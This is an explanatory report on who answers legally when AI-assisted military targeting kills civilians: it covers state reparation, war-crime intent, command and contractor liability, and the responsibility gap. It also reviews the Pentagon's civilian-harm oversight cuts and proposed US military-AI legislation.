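The army might say that the software malfunctioned, since lawyers traditionally do not treat harm from a technical error as a breach. Pacholska warns against extending this reasoning to every mistake by an AI system. A missile whose fin jams has malfunctioned, but a program that its users know to be wrong a tenth of the time is performing as expected when it misidentifies a house. The army has therefore accepted the risk of such errors and should answer for how it managed that risk.

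If there is a breach, the state owes reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, asks to whom the state is accountable. The family's surviving relatives have poor prospects because the claim generally belongs to their government, which needs a court whose jurisdiction both states accept. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 and settled before judgment. If the relatives' government had invited the foreign army in to fight the militia, it would probably not sue. The army might still make a voluntary payment, but as Pacholska points out, states make such payments for both obvious violations and lawful harm, so a payment does not show whether the strike was legal.

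### What the officer knew

A war crime requires more than a breach by the state. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the relevant crime is *intentionally* directing an attack against civilians. The officer must have meant to attack and have known that the people in the house were civilians. An honest mistake about that defeats the charge, even if it was careless. After the Kunduz strike, which killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital.

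Lawyers dispute whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, should be enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003, in a case about the siege of Sarajevo, that it could be. ICC judges have generally read their own statute as requiring something close to certainty. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) proposes legal responsibility for recklessness, among other reforms, and the UN mission on Iran relied on the concept in its finding about Minab. The officer in the example knew of a 10 per cent risk and did not use an available drone, and so would be at serious risk of conviction under a recklessness standard but would probably be acquitted under the ICC's.

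The known error rate complicates this. Each recommendation the officer approves has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, which is far from certainty. If the officer approves 100, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99 per cent. The officer can then be practically certain of having approved an attack on the wrong people, without knowing which attack it was.

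A prosecutor could argue that an officer who knows the system's error rate knows that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the officer intended a lawful target every time, and that the same reasoning would make anyone who fights a long war a criminal, because every method of finding targets has some error rate. As the law stands, the defence has the stronger argument. However, although the error rate cannot prove intent, it can still be good evidence of recklessness when the officer also skipped an easy check. The officer must also have known the relevant rate. The error rate for strikes on homes could be much higher than a 10 per cent rate for the whole list, for the reasons that apply to Lavender's homecoming alerts, and an officer who had heard only the overall figure would not know the rate for homes.

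National military law sets a lower threshold. American service members can be court-martialed for dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence. An American officer is more likely to face such a charge than an ICC trial, since the United States is not a member of the court. However, the charge would apply to the person who acted on the recommendation and not to whoever set the quota.

### Which commander could have known

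Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A program's mistake does not count because the doctrine covers only crimes committed by people. If an officer made an honest mistake and committed no crime because he or she lacked the required intent, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

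Prosecutors could instead charge the colonel for the colonel's own decisions, such as ordering approvals at a pace that ruled out verification. The colonel may also have known more than the officer. If the colonel had learned from a monthly audit that a quarter of recommended homes held no fighter, but kept the quota at 300, the case for recklessness would be stronger against the colonel than against the officer.

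If commanders answer only for what they know, they have a reason not to ask for audits. The "should have known" standard is meant to remove that incentive, but courts apply it cautiously when a commander is far from events. In 2018 ICC appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do about troops in another country. An army could address this by requiring audits and naming the officers who must read them, so that those officers could not plausibly claim ignorance.

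### Suing the company

American military contractors have had strong protection from product liability suits since *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Court barred suits over design defects when the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about.

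Some lower courts went further and barred nearly all suits connected with combat. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan killed five people with a bomb. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him, and Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the bomb, sued the company. The majority held that contractors are protected when they do what the government ordered or authorised, but not when they depart from its instructions.

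For the software in the example, liability would depend largely on who made which choices. If the army set the score threshold at 70 after the company warned it about the errors this would cause, the company would probably be protected. But if the army asked only for a program that finds militia bases, and the company trained it on phone records it knew were out of date, the case would resemble one the Court discussed, in which the government orders an air conditioner of a certain capacity but leaves its construction to the manufacturer. A standard commercial product also gets less protection than a custom one. Language models that a vendor sells to everyone could count as standard products, though no court has yet decided this for targeting software.

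Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* concludes that plaintiffs can now proceed by showing that a contractor departed from what the government wanted, and that contractors can expect more costly demands for documents. The three dissenting justices feared that such suits would put military decisions on trial and expose sensitive records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the ruling undercuts similar rules in other federal appeals courts, and Congress could restore the wider immunity by statute.

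Even so, the dead family's relatives would face a difficult case. The US government keeps its own immunity for wartime combat activities and can ask a court to withhold secret evidence. The company would argue that the officer's approval, not its software, caused the deaths. *Hencely* concerned an American soldier and negligent supervision, so it is unclear how far it helps a foreign civilian suing over an algorithm. An American soldier whom the same software marked as an enemy would have a better chance.

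### A gap in responsibility, or blame in the wrong place

In this example the state probably owes reparation that nobody will claim, the officer and the colonel may have committed no crime, and the company may be immune. Philosophers call the absence of anyone to blame a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that we hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, and that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully foresee what it will do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice the machine made, and meaningless to punish the machine. He held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he thought it would be unethical to use such weapons.

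This argument does not seem to apply to decision support, because a person always decides. The officer could have rejected the recommendation or launched the drone. Pacholska gives a broader reply, which also covers autonomous weapons: a commander decided to use the system, the state answers for the commander, and any gap comes from the rules on honest mistakes, which long predate AI. On this view, a commander misled by a program is in the same legal position as one deceived by a lying informant, who may also be blameless.

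These replies are right that somebody acted, but a person can make a decision without being culpable for it. An officer who sees only a name and a score, and has no source to check and no time to ask questions, has only weak control over the outcome. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, draw on Israel's reported use of such systems to argue that the systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands" problem, in which an output reflects choices by designers, data staff and users at different times. Each contribution may be too small or too innocent to blame. Intelligence work done by people has the same problem, but software can spread one mistake across thousands of recommendations.

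Tracing the decision back to whoever created the conditions for the mistake usually closes more of the responsibility gap than examining the final approval. In the example, the colonel set a quota that made 40-second reviews normal. One can accept Matthias's point that nobody could foresee this particular error and still blame the colonel, who could easily foresee errors of this kind. That leaves the cases in which everyone acted reasonably and civilians died anyway. Such cases exist, but they are probably much rarer than cases in which nobody faces any consequence.

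The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person gets blamed when a whole system fails. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying manually at that height, lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

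The military has sometimes blamed people in this way, but more often it has blamed nobody. Investigators mainly blamed the Gettysburg's captain even though the ship's equipment had also failed. The military punished nobody for the Vincennes accident or the Kabul drone strike. People are therefore most likely to become crumple zones where discipline is easy and criminal proof is hard, as with a junior officer whose name is on the approval. An inquiry can guard against this by asking whether a typical colleague with the same screen and quota would have made the same choice. If so, punishing the person on shift will not prevent similar mistakes.

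### Paying without proof of fault

In 2016 Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons, under which a state would compensate people for serious harm without anyone having to prove a crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. The relatives in the example would have to show that the army's strike destroyed the house and killed the family, but not what the officer knew or how the software worked.

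A precedent outside war is a 1972 convention that makes a state liable for damage on the ground caused by a space object it launched, regardless of fault. Canada claimed compensation under it after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. Pacholska notes that international law has only specific regimes of this sort and no general rule on states' liability for their objects.

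Supporters also expect that a state which pays for every mistake will want to make fewer, but the effect might be small. The US settlement for Flight 655 averaged about $213,000 per victim. If 1 per cent of 13,000 strikes each hit a wrong house and killed five people, the state would owe about $139 million for 650 deaths at that rate, without adjusting for inflation. A large military could absorb that. The published list of claims might change behaviour more than the payments would, because it would reveal how many such strikes there were.

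Critics can object that a rich state would see the payments as the price of a licence to kill civilians. An enemy that hides among civilians would increase the attacker's payments, and might even benefit if its own officials distributed the money. States that now refuse to admit civilian deaths would have a financial reason to keep refusing. Measures such as paying relatives directly through a neutral body and keeping criminal liability alongside the payments could reduce some of these problems. The largest obstacle is that states would have to agree, and the ones that strike most often have the most to lose. A state could start alone by paying for harm from software-assisted strikes under its own law.

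### When a score stands in for a judgement

A recommendation can also mislead by changing how officers understand their legal duties. Jessica Dorsey makes this argument most fully in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. She holds that proportionality is a final safeguard, relevant only after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution and still expects some civilian harm. It has no formula and requires a reasonable commander's judgement about a particular attack, but software encourages officers to treat it as a calculation.

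Dorsey's main example predates AI. US forces used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a more senior officer's approval. The military scholar Geoffrey Corn explains that these numbers were meant to trigger closer review and did not define what was lawful. Dorsey argues that they still worked as anchors, because once a headquarters has set a number, harm below it starts to feel acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

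In the example, suppose the software estimates three civilian deaths and headquarters requires higher approval for estimates above five. The officer sees that three is below five and proceeds. Nobody asks whether the strike could wait until the family goes out, although the duty of precaution requires asking that first. The estimate also assumes that the militia leader is there. If he is not, the strike has no military advantage and no number of deaths is acceptable. A well-calibrated score of 87 would mean a 13 per cent chance that he is absent, but the law sets no percentage at which an officer may stop doubting. Additional Protocol I provides only that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt.

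The strongest objection is that proportionality has always involved calculation. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that it already rests on weighing costs against benefits, which is why AI fits it so well. If so, commanders without the software would reason the same way with cruder figures. Dorsey partly agrees. She traces this habit of calculation to the Vietnam War and says that AI extends it. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* also finds that AI makes the law of targeting more mechanical and objective. That need not be bad for civilians. Two commanders with a broad margin of judgement can reach opposite conclusions about the same house, and an explicit estimate of deaths can at least be compared with the number of people who died.

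Dorsey wants armies to make this comparison, using the same measures before and after a strike, so she objects to figures only when they are used to end an inquiry. Taylor Woodcock, whose work the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) summarises, concludes that current systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires. An officer could accept that and still find a good estimate useful as one input to the judgement.

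Nobody seems to have measured how much such estimates distort commanders' judgement. Dorsey's evidence that reliance on software erodes skill comes from other fields, including a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer. Researchers could give military lawyers and commanders the same strike file with an estimate of two civilian deaths, an estimate of twelve, or no estimate. The anchoring argument would be well supported if approvals followed the number even when the file plainly contradicted it, and if officers who saw the lower estimate asked fewer questions about waiting or using a smaller weapon.

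### The records an investigator needs

States must investigate possible war crimes, but the laws of war do not specify what evidence they must collect, according to Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult*. The ICRC recommends using all feasible means. Critics have often accused states of concluding too readily that harm was an accident when the cause was systemic. Without good records, an investigator cannot easily tell an accident from harm with a systemic cause.

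Each kind of liability depends on different facts, so a log that covers only the final approval is not enough.

| Who might answer | What the investigator must find out | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Which checks were feasible, and which ones staff skipped | Dates and sources of the data, sources the officer opened, drones and analysts available at the time |
| The officer | What the officer saw and knew | The screen as it appeared, with score and warnings; time spent; training on error rates |
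| The commander | What information reached the commander, and what orders followed | Audit results with a list of readers; orders on quotas, thresholds and review times |
| The company | Whether the product departed from the contract or hid a known danger | Specifications, model version, fault reports, warnings to the army |

The log must include the original output as well as the means to reproduce it. An investigator who has the same model version and data can rerun an image classifier and see whether a newer photograph would have changed its answer. A language model's answers vary between runs, so staff must also save the text the officer read. Investigators can learn what affects a model's output by rerunning it, even when nobody can explain its inner workings, so the "black box" is less of an obstacle to them.

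Armies should also keep the recommendations that officers rejected. If the officer in the example had approved 299 of that day's 300 recommendations, the approval of the house would look routine, and an investigator would want to know whether colleagues had done the same. At 100 megabytes per strike, the records of 13,000 strikes would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive, so storage doesn't justify keeping less. Secrecy is a stronger concern, because stolen records would reveal sources and methods. An army could encrypt the records and give a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command, so that the people under investigation could not alter it.

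Logs do not show what an officer was thinking. An officer who spent forty seconds on a screen may have been careless, or experienced enough to judge quickly, or may have discussed the same house in a phone call that the system did not capture. Investigators would still need to interview the officer soon after the strike, before witnesses' memories converge on a shared account, as they did on the Vincennes. The officer's record of catching planted errors would help investigators interpret the interview. If the officer had caught 28 of the last 30, the approval would look like an isolated lapse. If the officer had caught only three, and the colonel had seen that result and kept the quota, the colonel would bear more responsibility.

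## Reviews of civilian-harm oversight and the laws proposed

Logs are of little use unless someone is assigned to read them. The Pentagon gave that job to a network of specialists under a 2022 plan for civilian harm mitigation, meaning the staff, data and procedures a military uses to foresee, reduce, investigate and answer for harm to civilians. The Pentagon has since cut most of those specialists.

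### The 2022 plan

Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered the plan five months after the Kabul drone strike and published it in August 2022. It had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, which the commands and armed services were to finish by September 2025.

Under the Pentagon's civilian protection plan, specialists would study the civilians around a target before a strike. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how these specialists watch people going in and out of a building, to tell a headquarters from a school, and ask whether a smaller bomb would be enough. A red team would argue against the prevailing view of the target. After a strike, an assessment cell in the command would collect reports of harm and judge which were credible. The findings would go into a shared database that the Army was building. The Army-run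 Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff, look for patterns and pass lessons back to the people who choose targets. The plan also covered responses to affected families, such as an acknowledgement or a payment.

In the warehouse example, a relative of the dead might report the strike, and the cell would record an outdated entry as the cause. One such case looks like bad luck, but if the Center found the same cause behind nine strikes in three commands, it could press for a recheck of old entries everywhere.

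Congress has made parts of this compulsory. A 2018 law requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and a senior civilian official who oversees compliance with it. A 2022 law requires the defence secretary to operate the Center.

According to Lawfare's *The New Defense Department Plan to Curb Civilian Harm*, the law of armed conflict also requires that investigators have had no role in the decisions behind the attack, consider all reasonably available sources, including civil society groups, and avoid unreasonable delay. The Pentagon gave the Minab inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which seems to meet the first requirement. The second is hard to judge because the findings are unpublished, and the inquiry has done badly on the third.

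### The inspector general's review

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined how much of the plan the department had carried out. From October 2024 to September 2025, evaluators requested documents from commands, services and intelligence agencies, visited the Center and the special operations headquarters at Fort Bragg, and met nine outside groups, including Airwars. They rated progress on all 133 actions and published the results in May 2026.

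By February 2025 the department had written a policy, hired staff, updated its targeting doctrine and begun teaching courses. The evaluators rated seven of the 11 objectives "mostly complete" and four "partially complete", though their appendix lists six and five. The criteria for "mostly complete" were more lenient than the label suggests. The evaluators gave an action that rating if more than half of the responsible organisations had finished it or were on track, and an objective if more than half of its actions qualified. An objective could therefore in principle be rated "mostly complete" with little more than a quarter of its assignments on track and none finished.

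In July 2025 the evaluators downgraded all 11 objectives to "at risk". In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary had each sent Defense Secretary Hegseth proposals to eliminate or sharply reduce the Center. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department behaved as if he had approved the proposals. An official at one command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. Another official did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The Army halted all its work under the plan, including funding for red-team instructors.

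The steering committee of senior officials who ran the programme met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024. It had not met again by September 2025.

The Army also stopped paying for the database, which commands were due to start using on 1 October 2025. The evaluators describe it as on track in one passage but report in another that user testing had found it unusable, so renewed funding would not have produced a working system at once. Losing the database still matters a great deal, because the Center needed it for three of its nine legal duties and it was the obvious place to record whether software had helped to choose a target.

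Some of the failures came before the cuts. The committee did not settle which organisation was responsible for each action until December 2024, in the last year of the plan. Fourteen organisations had trouble hiring and training qualified people. Organisations entered their own results into the committee's progress-tracking tool, and a policy official admitted that the data was incomplete and inaccurate. Officials refused to let the evaluators use the tool or watch a committee meeting. These faults were good grounds for reforming the programme, but they give no reason to think that the work was unnecessary.

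Two smaller findings bear directly on decision-support software. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, standardised the words that doctrine uses for levels of certainty. But doctrine is only advice, and the Joint Staff did not define how certain an officer must be to positively identify a target. An officer who sees a score of 87 therefore has no common rule for whether that is enough. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for standard terms. The assessment cells also lacked a minimum list of questions to answer. Such a list could include whether software had nominated, ranked or confirmed the target. Airwars has read hundreds of assessments, and none of them examined this.

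The evaluators finished their work five months before the war with Iran, so the review cannot show how the remaining staff performed in it.

### The department's response

The inspector general recommended that the department plan how to comply with both laws, including the staff and tools it would need. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied in December 2025 that the department already complied, since it had named the senior official and the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for such a plan and wanted the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities. He expected to finish reviewing the Center by the end of January 2026 and the policy by the end of that year.

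The inspector general rejected this answer because the law also requires the official to oversee compliance and gives the Center specific tasks. The Joint Staff partly agreed with a second recommendation, to give commands sample guidance and training, but objected to speeding up that work. Both recommendations were unresolved when the review came out.

Two days later, at a House hearing, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told him the department was breaking the law, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The inspector general had concluded only that the department "may not comply".

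Others thought the review was too gentle. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former chief of harm assessments at the Center called it a "whitewash". The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, noted concerns that the office may not be politically independent, given the new inspector general's actions and earlier ties to the Trump administration. CIVIC nevertheless wrote in Just Security that much of the review agreed with its own research. An office under political pressure has little reason to exaggerate the department's failures, so its criticisms are probably sound, though it may have understated the failures.

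### Staffing since the cuts

Fadel and Bowman report that the number of civilian-harm specialists fell from more than 150 to about two dozen, a cut of about 84 per cent. Hegseth had first polled commanders on three options: cutting the staff by 65 per cent, keeping one small central office, or closing the programme. Megan Rose, a ProPublica reporter who saw the poll, told Fadel and Bowman that every commander opposed the cuts. The final cut was deeper than the 65 per cent option, the mildest of the three.

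Senior officers kept pressing for the civilian-protection programme, and a proposal to restore it to about 70 people was awaiting Hegseth's signature in late August 2026. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026) also reports that a partial restoration was possible.

The number of deaths the cuts caused is harder to establish. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the plan's policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. Some of these officials may have worked on the programme, and nobody has compared commands that kept their specialists with commands that lost them. Specialists do seem to be in short supply, since half-hour reviews at the pace of the Iran war would occupy about 15 people a day, most of the two dozen left for the whole world.

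Checks on civilian harm after strikes have weakened too. The Pentagon's annual report acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in 2025, a total that excludes deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The boat strikes have killed more than 200 people, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In May the American commander of the Iran war said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, The Intercept reported. If that is right, any official count for 2026 will depend as much on what the military can verify as on the harm it did.

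Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the civilian-harm work. Two dozen people may well need help sorting reports, but if the assistant wrongly marks a true report as not credible, the case may end there and the mistake may stay hidden. A fair test would include allegations that the military first rejected and later accepted, such as those about the Kabul strike, and count how many the assistant dismissed.

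### Letters, a hearing and the bills

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March 2026 to ask whether Maven or other AI had identified the Minab school as a target. The Intercept (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote in July that Hegseth's cuts had left the department unable to meet its legal duties. The lawmakers could not compel an answer to either letter because the Democrats were in the minority.

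The September hearing took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can hear witnesses but cannot write laws. Military Times quotes Mysyshyn as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. Feldstein warned against blaming AI for everything, since it can also verify intelligence and spot changes in imagery.

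In May and June, senators introduced several bills on military AI. The table summarises what five of them would require, based on Just Security's analysis.

| Bill and sponsors | Testing | Human decision | Records and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDA Act (Coons, Reed) | Throughout a system's life | Sorts systems by how much human judgement they need | Monitoring after fielding |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | With realistic civilian presence, including how people and machines interact | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | A store of incidents and failures |
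| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | For a waiver, an error rate no higher than a trained operator's | Bans lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement | Relies mainly on bans |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Throughout a system's life | Sends uncertain or odd outputs to a person for further review | Audit records for high-consequence uses, notices to Congress |
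| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Design and tests that help people understand the system | Commanders or operators must understand the context of use | Keeps records of targeting decisions |

A sixth bill, the WARP Act, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills and performance of its staff. The findings would help show whether people who defer to software lose the ability to check it.

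Slotkin's error-rate condition is the closest any of the proposals comes to a pass mark, but it needs a definition of error. Suppose human analysts wrongly flag 5 per cent of civilian buildings and miss 20 per cent of launchers, while a program wrongly flags 10 per cent and misses 5 per cent. In a test set with equal numbers of both, the program has a lower overall error rate, 7.5 per cent against 12.5, but endangers twice as many civilian buildings.

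### The defence authorisation act

The bills' best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill, in which both chambers included AI provisions.

Section 1647 of the Senate version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to understand the context in which they use a system and be able to supervise and stop its use of force. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, review them during development and before fielding, test them in realistic conditions, and train staff to question and override their output. It would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep an accountable human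 chain of command.

The House version is looser, but its Section 1524 addresses decision support most directly. It would extend Directive 3000.09, the weapons policy that leaves out software that recommends targets, to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The update would have to cover audit, testing, training and human intervention. Another section would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses.

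President Trump, by contrast, ordered the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and an updated directive within 90 days in a memorandum of 5 June, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill soon afterwards by 18 votes to 9.

None of this was law by mid-November 2026. In July, the House narrowly passed its version and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain because the two chambers still have to agree a joint text and a defence budget. Senator Tim Kaine expects them to settle both at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

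Stand-alone bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Adam Smith and Jack Reed, a sponsor of the RAIDA Act, as next in line to chair the armed services committees. Chairs can seek subpoenas, so they may press harder for answers to the questions in the March letter. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) suggest what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting.

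A new law might change little. Congress already requires the Center and the civilian-casualty policy, yet the department let most of the staff go while both laws were in force. War on the Rocks adds that the administration has disputed Congress's authority to limit its power, or declined to follow some requirements in last year's act. It concludes that Congress has to enforce its rules through funding, oversight and, if necessary, impeachment. For AI in targeting, the most practical way to do this is probably to withhold some of a system's funding until the department delivers the system's test results and logs.

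### What the proposals leave out

Critics' most serious complaint is that the military has few ways to tell whether AI contributed to a wrongful strike. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA raised this at the September hearing and proposed adding AI to the annual casualty report required by Section 1057 of an earlier defence act. The Pentagon does not currently have to include it.

Her proposal would work best with a fixed set of answers for each incident: software nominated the target, software informed the decision in another way, no software was involved, or the military does not know. The share of "does not know" answers would show how good the records are. The report would also have to give the share of all strikes that used AI. Maven supported almost every American strike in Iran, so almost every wrongful strike there would be recorded as involving AI, even if the software had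 made strikes safer.

The Senate's incident repository would miss some of the most important cases. At Barisha, Maven reportedly detected a real vehicle, but the people in it were farm workers. At Minab, the software may have displayed an old entry as its designers intended. An engineer would not necessarily count either as a system failure. Just Security argues more generally that the bills are better designed to find technical faults than to trace how those faults affect civilians. It would be better for the repository to record any credible report of civilian harm from a strike in which AI played a part, whether or not the system malfunctioned.

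None of the Senate bills systematically requires a study of the likely effects on civilians before a system is fielded, and none covers reviews after a strike. They concentrate on the final decision to use force and barely address the earlier steps in which software nominates targets and analyses people's habits. They also set no limit on the pace of recommendations, so an officer who receives 300 a day, with authority to override them but no time to examine them, would satisfy much of the proposed wording.

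One critic of Gillibrand's bill told Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to say the bill would prohibit military uses of AI, because a senior Pentagon official could still approve high-consequence ones such as support for lethal targeting. The same is true of many of these rules, which set who must sign and what they must record, though the signature does give investigators a named person to question.

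### Britain and the United Nations

Britain has less civilian-harm oversight to repair than the United States because it built less. Overton criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm, and no British law requires an annual report on civilian casualties, as American law does. For years the ministry acknowledged only one civilian death in its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

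The gap will matter more as strikes speed up. In 2025 British forces tried out ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, at a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. An exercise can measure the time saved but not the harm to civilians. Unless the ministry starts recording civilian harm before it fields such a system, it will have no baseline for judging whether the system changes the level of harm.

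UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which were open to groups outside government. Their scope was broad enough to include decision support, unlike the mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons. But General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and informal exchanges cannot adopt rules.

Several groups of governments have also issued declarations, none of them legally binding. They include the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023; the Paris Declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, from the 2025 AI Action Summit; and the closing documents of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. Human Rights Watch objects to the declarations' vague language of "responsibility", which it fears could obscure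 states' existing duties.

Those existing duties bind armies with or without a declaration. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a targeting method which leaves no time to verify targets cannot then use the lack of time as its excuse. This is an advocacy group's reading of the duty of precaution, and no court seems to have tested it on AI, but it follows naturally from the word "feasible" in that duty. Commanders at Minab who skipped re-verification to have targets ready for the first day would find it hard to argue that checking was impossible. However, the law of armed conflict does not require an army to log its software's recommendations or publish anything about them.

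### Secrecy and speed

Armies have two serious objections to all this, the first being that disclosure helps the enemy. If the Pentagon published that a model finds 90 per cent of launchers in desert but 30 per cent in jungle, an opponent would move its launchers into the jungle. Knowing which phone signals raise a person's score would be just as useful to someone avoiding detection.

The objection is much weaker against publishing whether AI played a part in a particular strike. The Pentagon discloses this itself when it chooses. In June 2026 its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn court filing that xAI's model Grok had contributed to work in Maven behind "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", Just Security reports. If the department can describe the software's role in those strikes for a lawsuit, it should be able to describe it for the strike that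 killed a student in Iraq. Error rates by terrain could go to an inspector and the congressional committees in a classified annex. Gillibrand's bill already allows a delay in notifying Congress where immediate disclosure would endanger national security.

The second objection is speed. Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and restrictive rules hold troops back. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, makes a narrower argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* He doubts that a system designed for counter-insurgency, where a crew might watch one house for days, would be useful in a much faster and larger war against a country like China. The 2022 plan's drafters insisted that the system would work in both kinds of war, but nobody has tried it in a large one.

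Deptula is probably right that specialists could not study every target in such a war, but they would not need to. They could concentrate on targets in towns, since a warship at sea or a radar on an empty headland has few civilians near it. Automatic software logs and reviews held a week after a strike would not slow anyone down.

The commands also dispute that protecting civilians reduces military effectiveness. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that losing the programme raised the risk to their troops and missions, and that misidentified targets waste munitions and pull staff away from their usual work. These officials were defending their own staff and budgets, which makes their view somewhat less reliable, but they are also the people the cuts were supposed to free.
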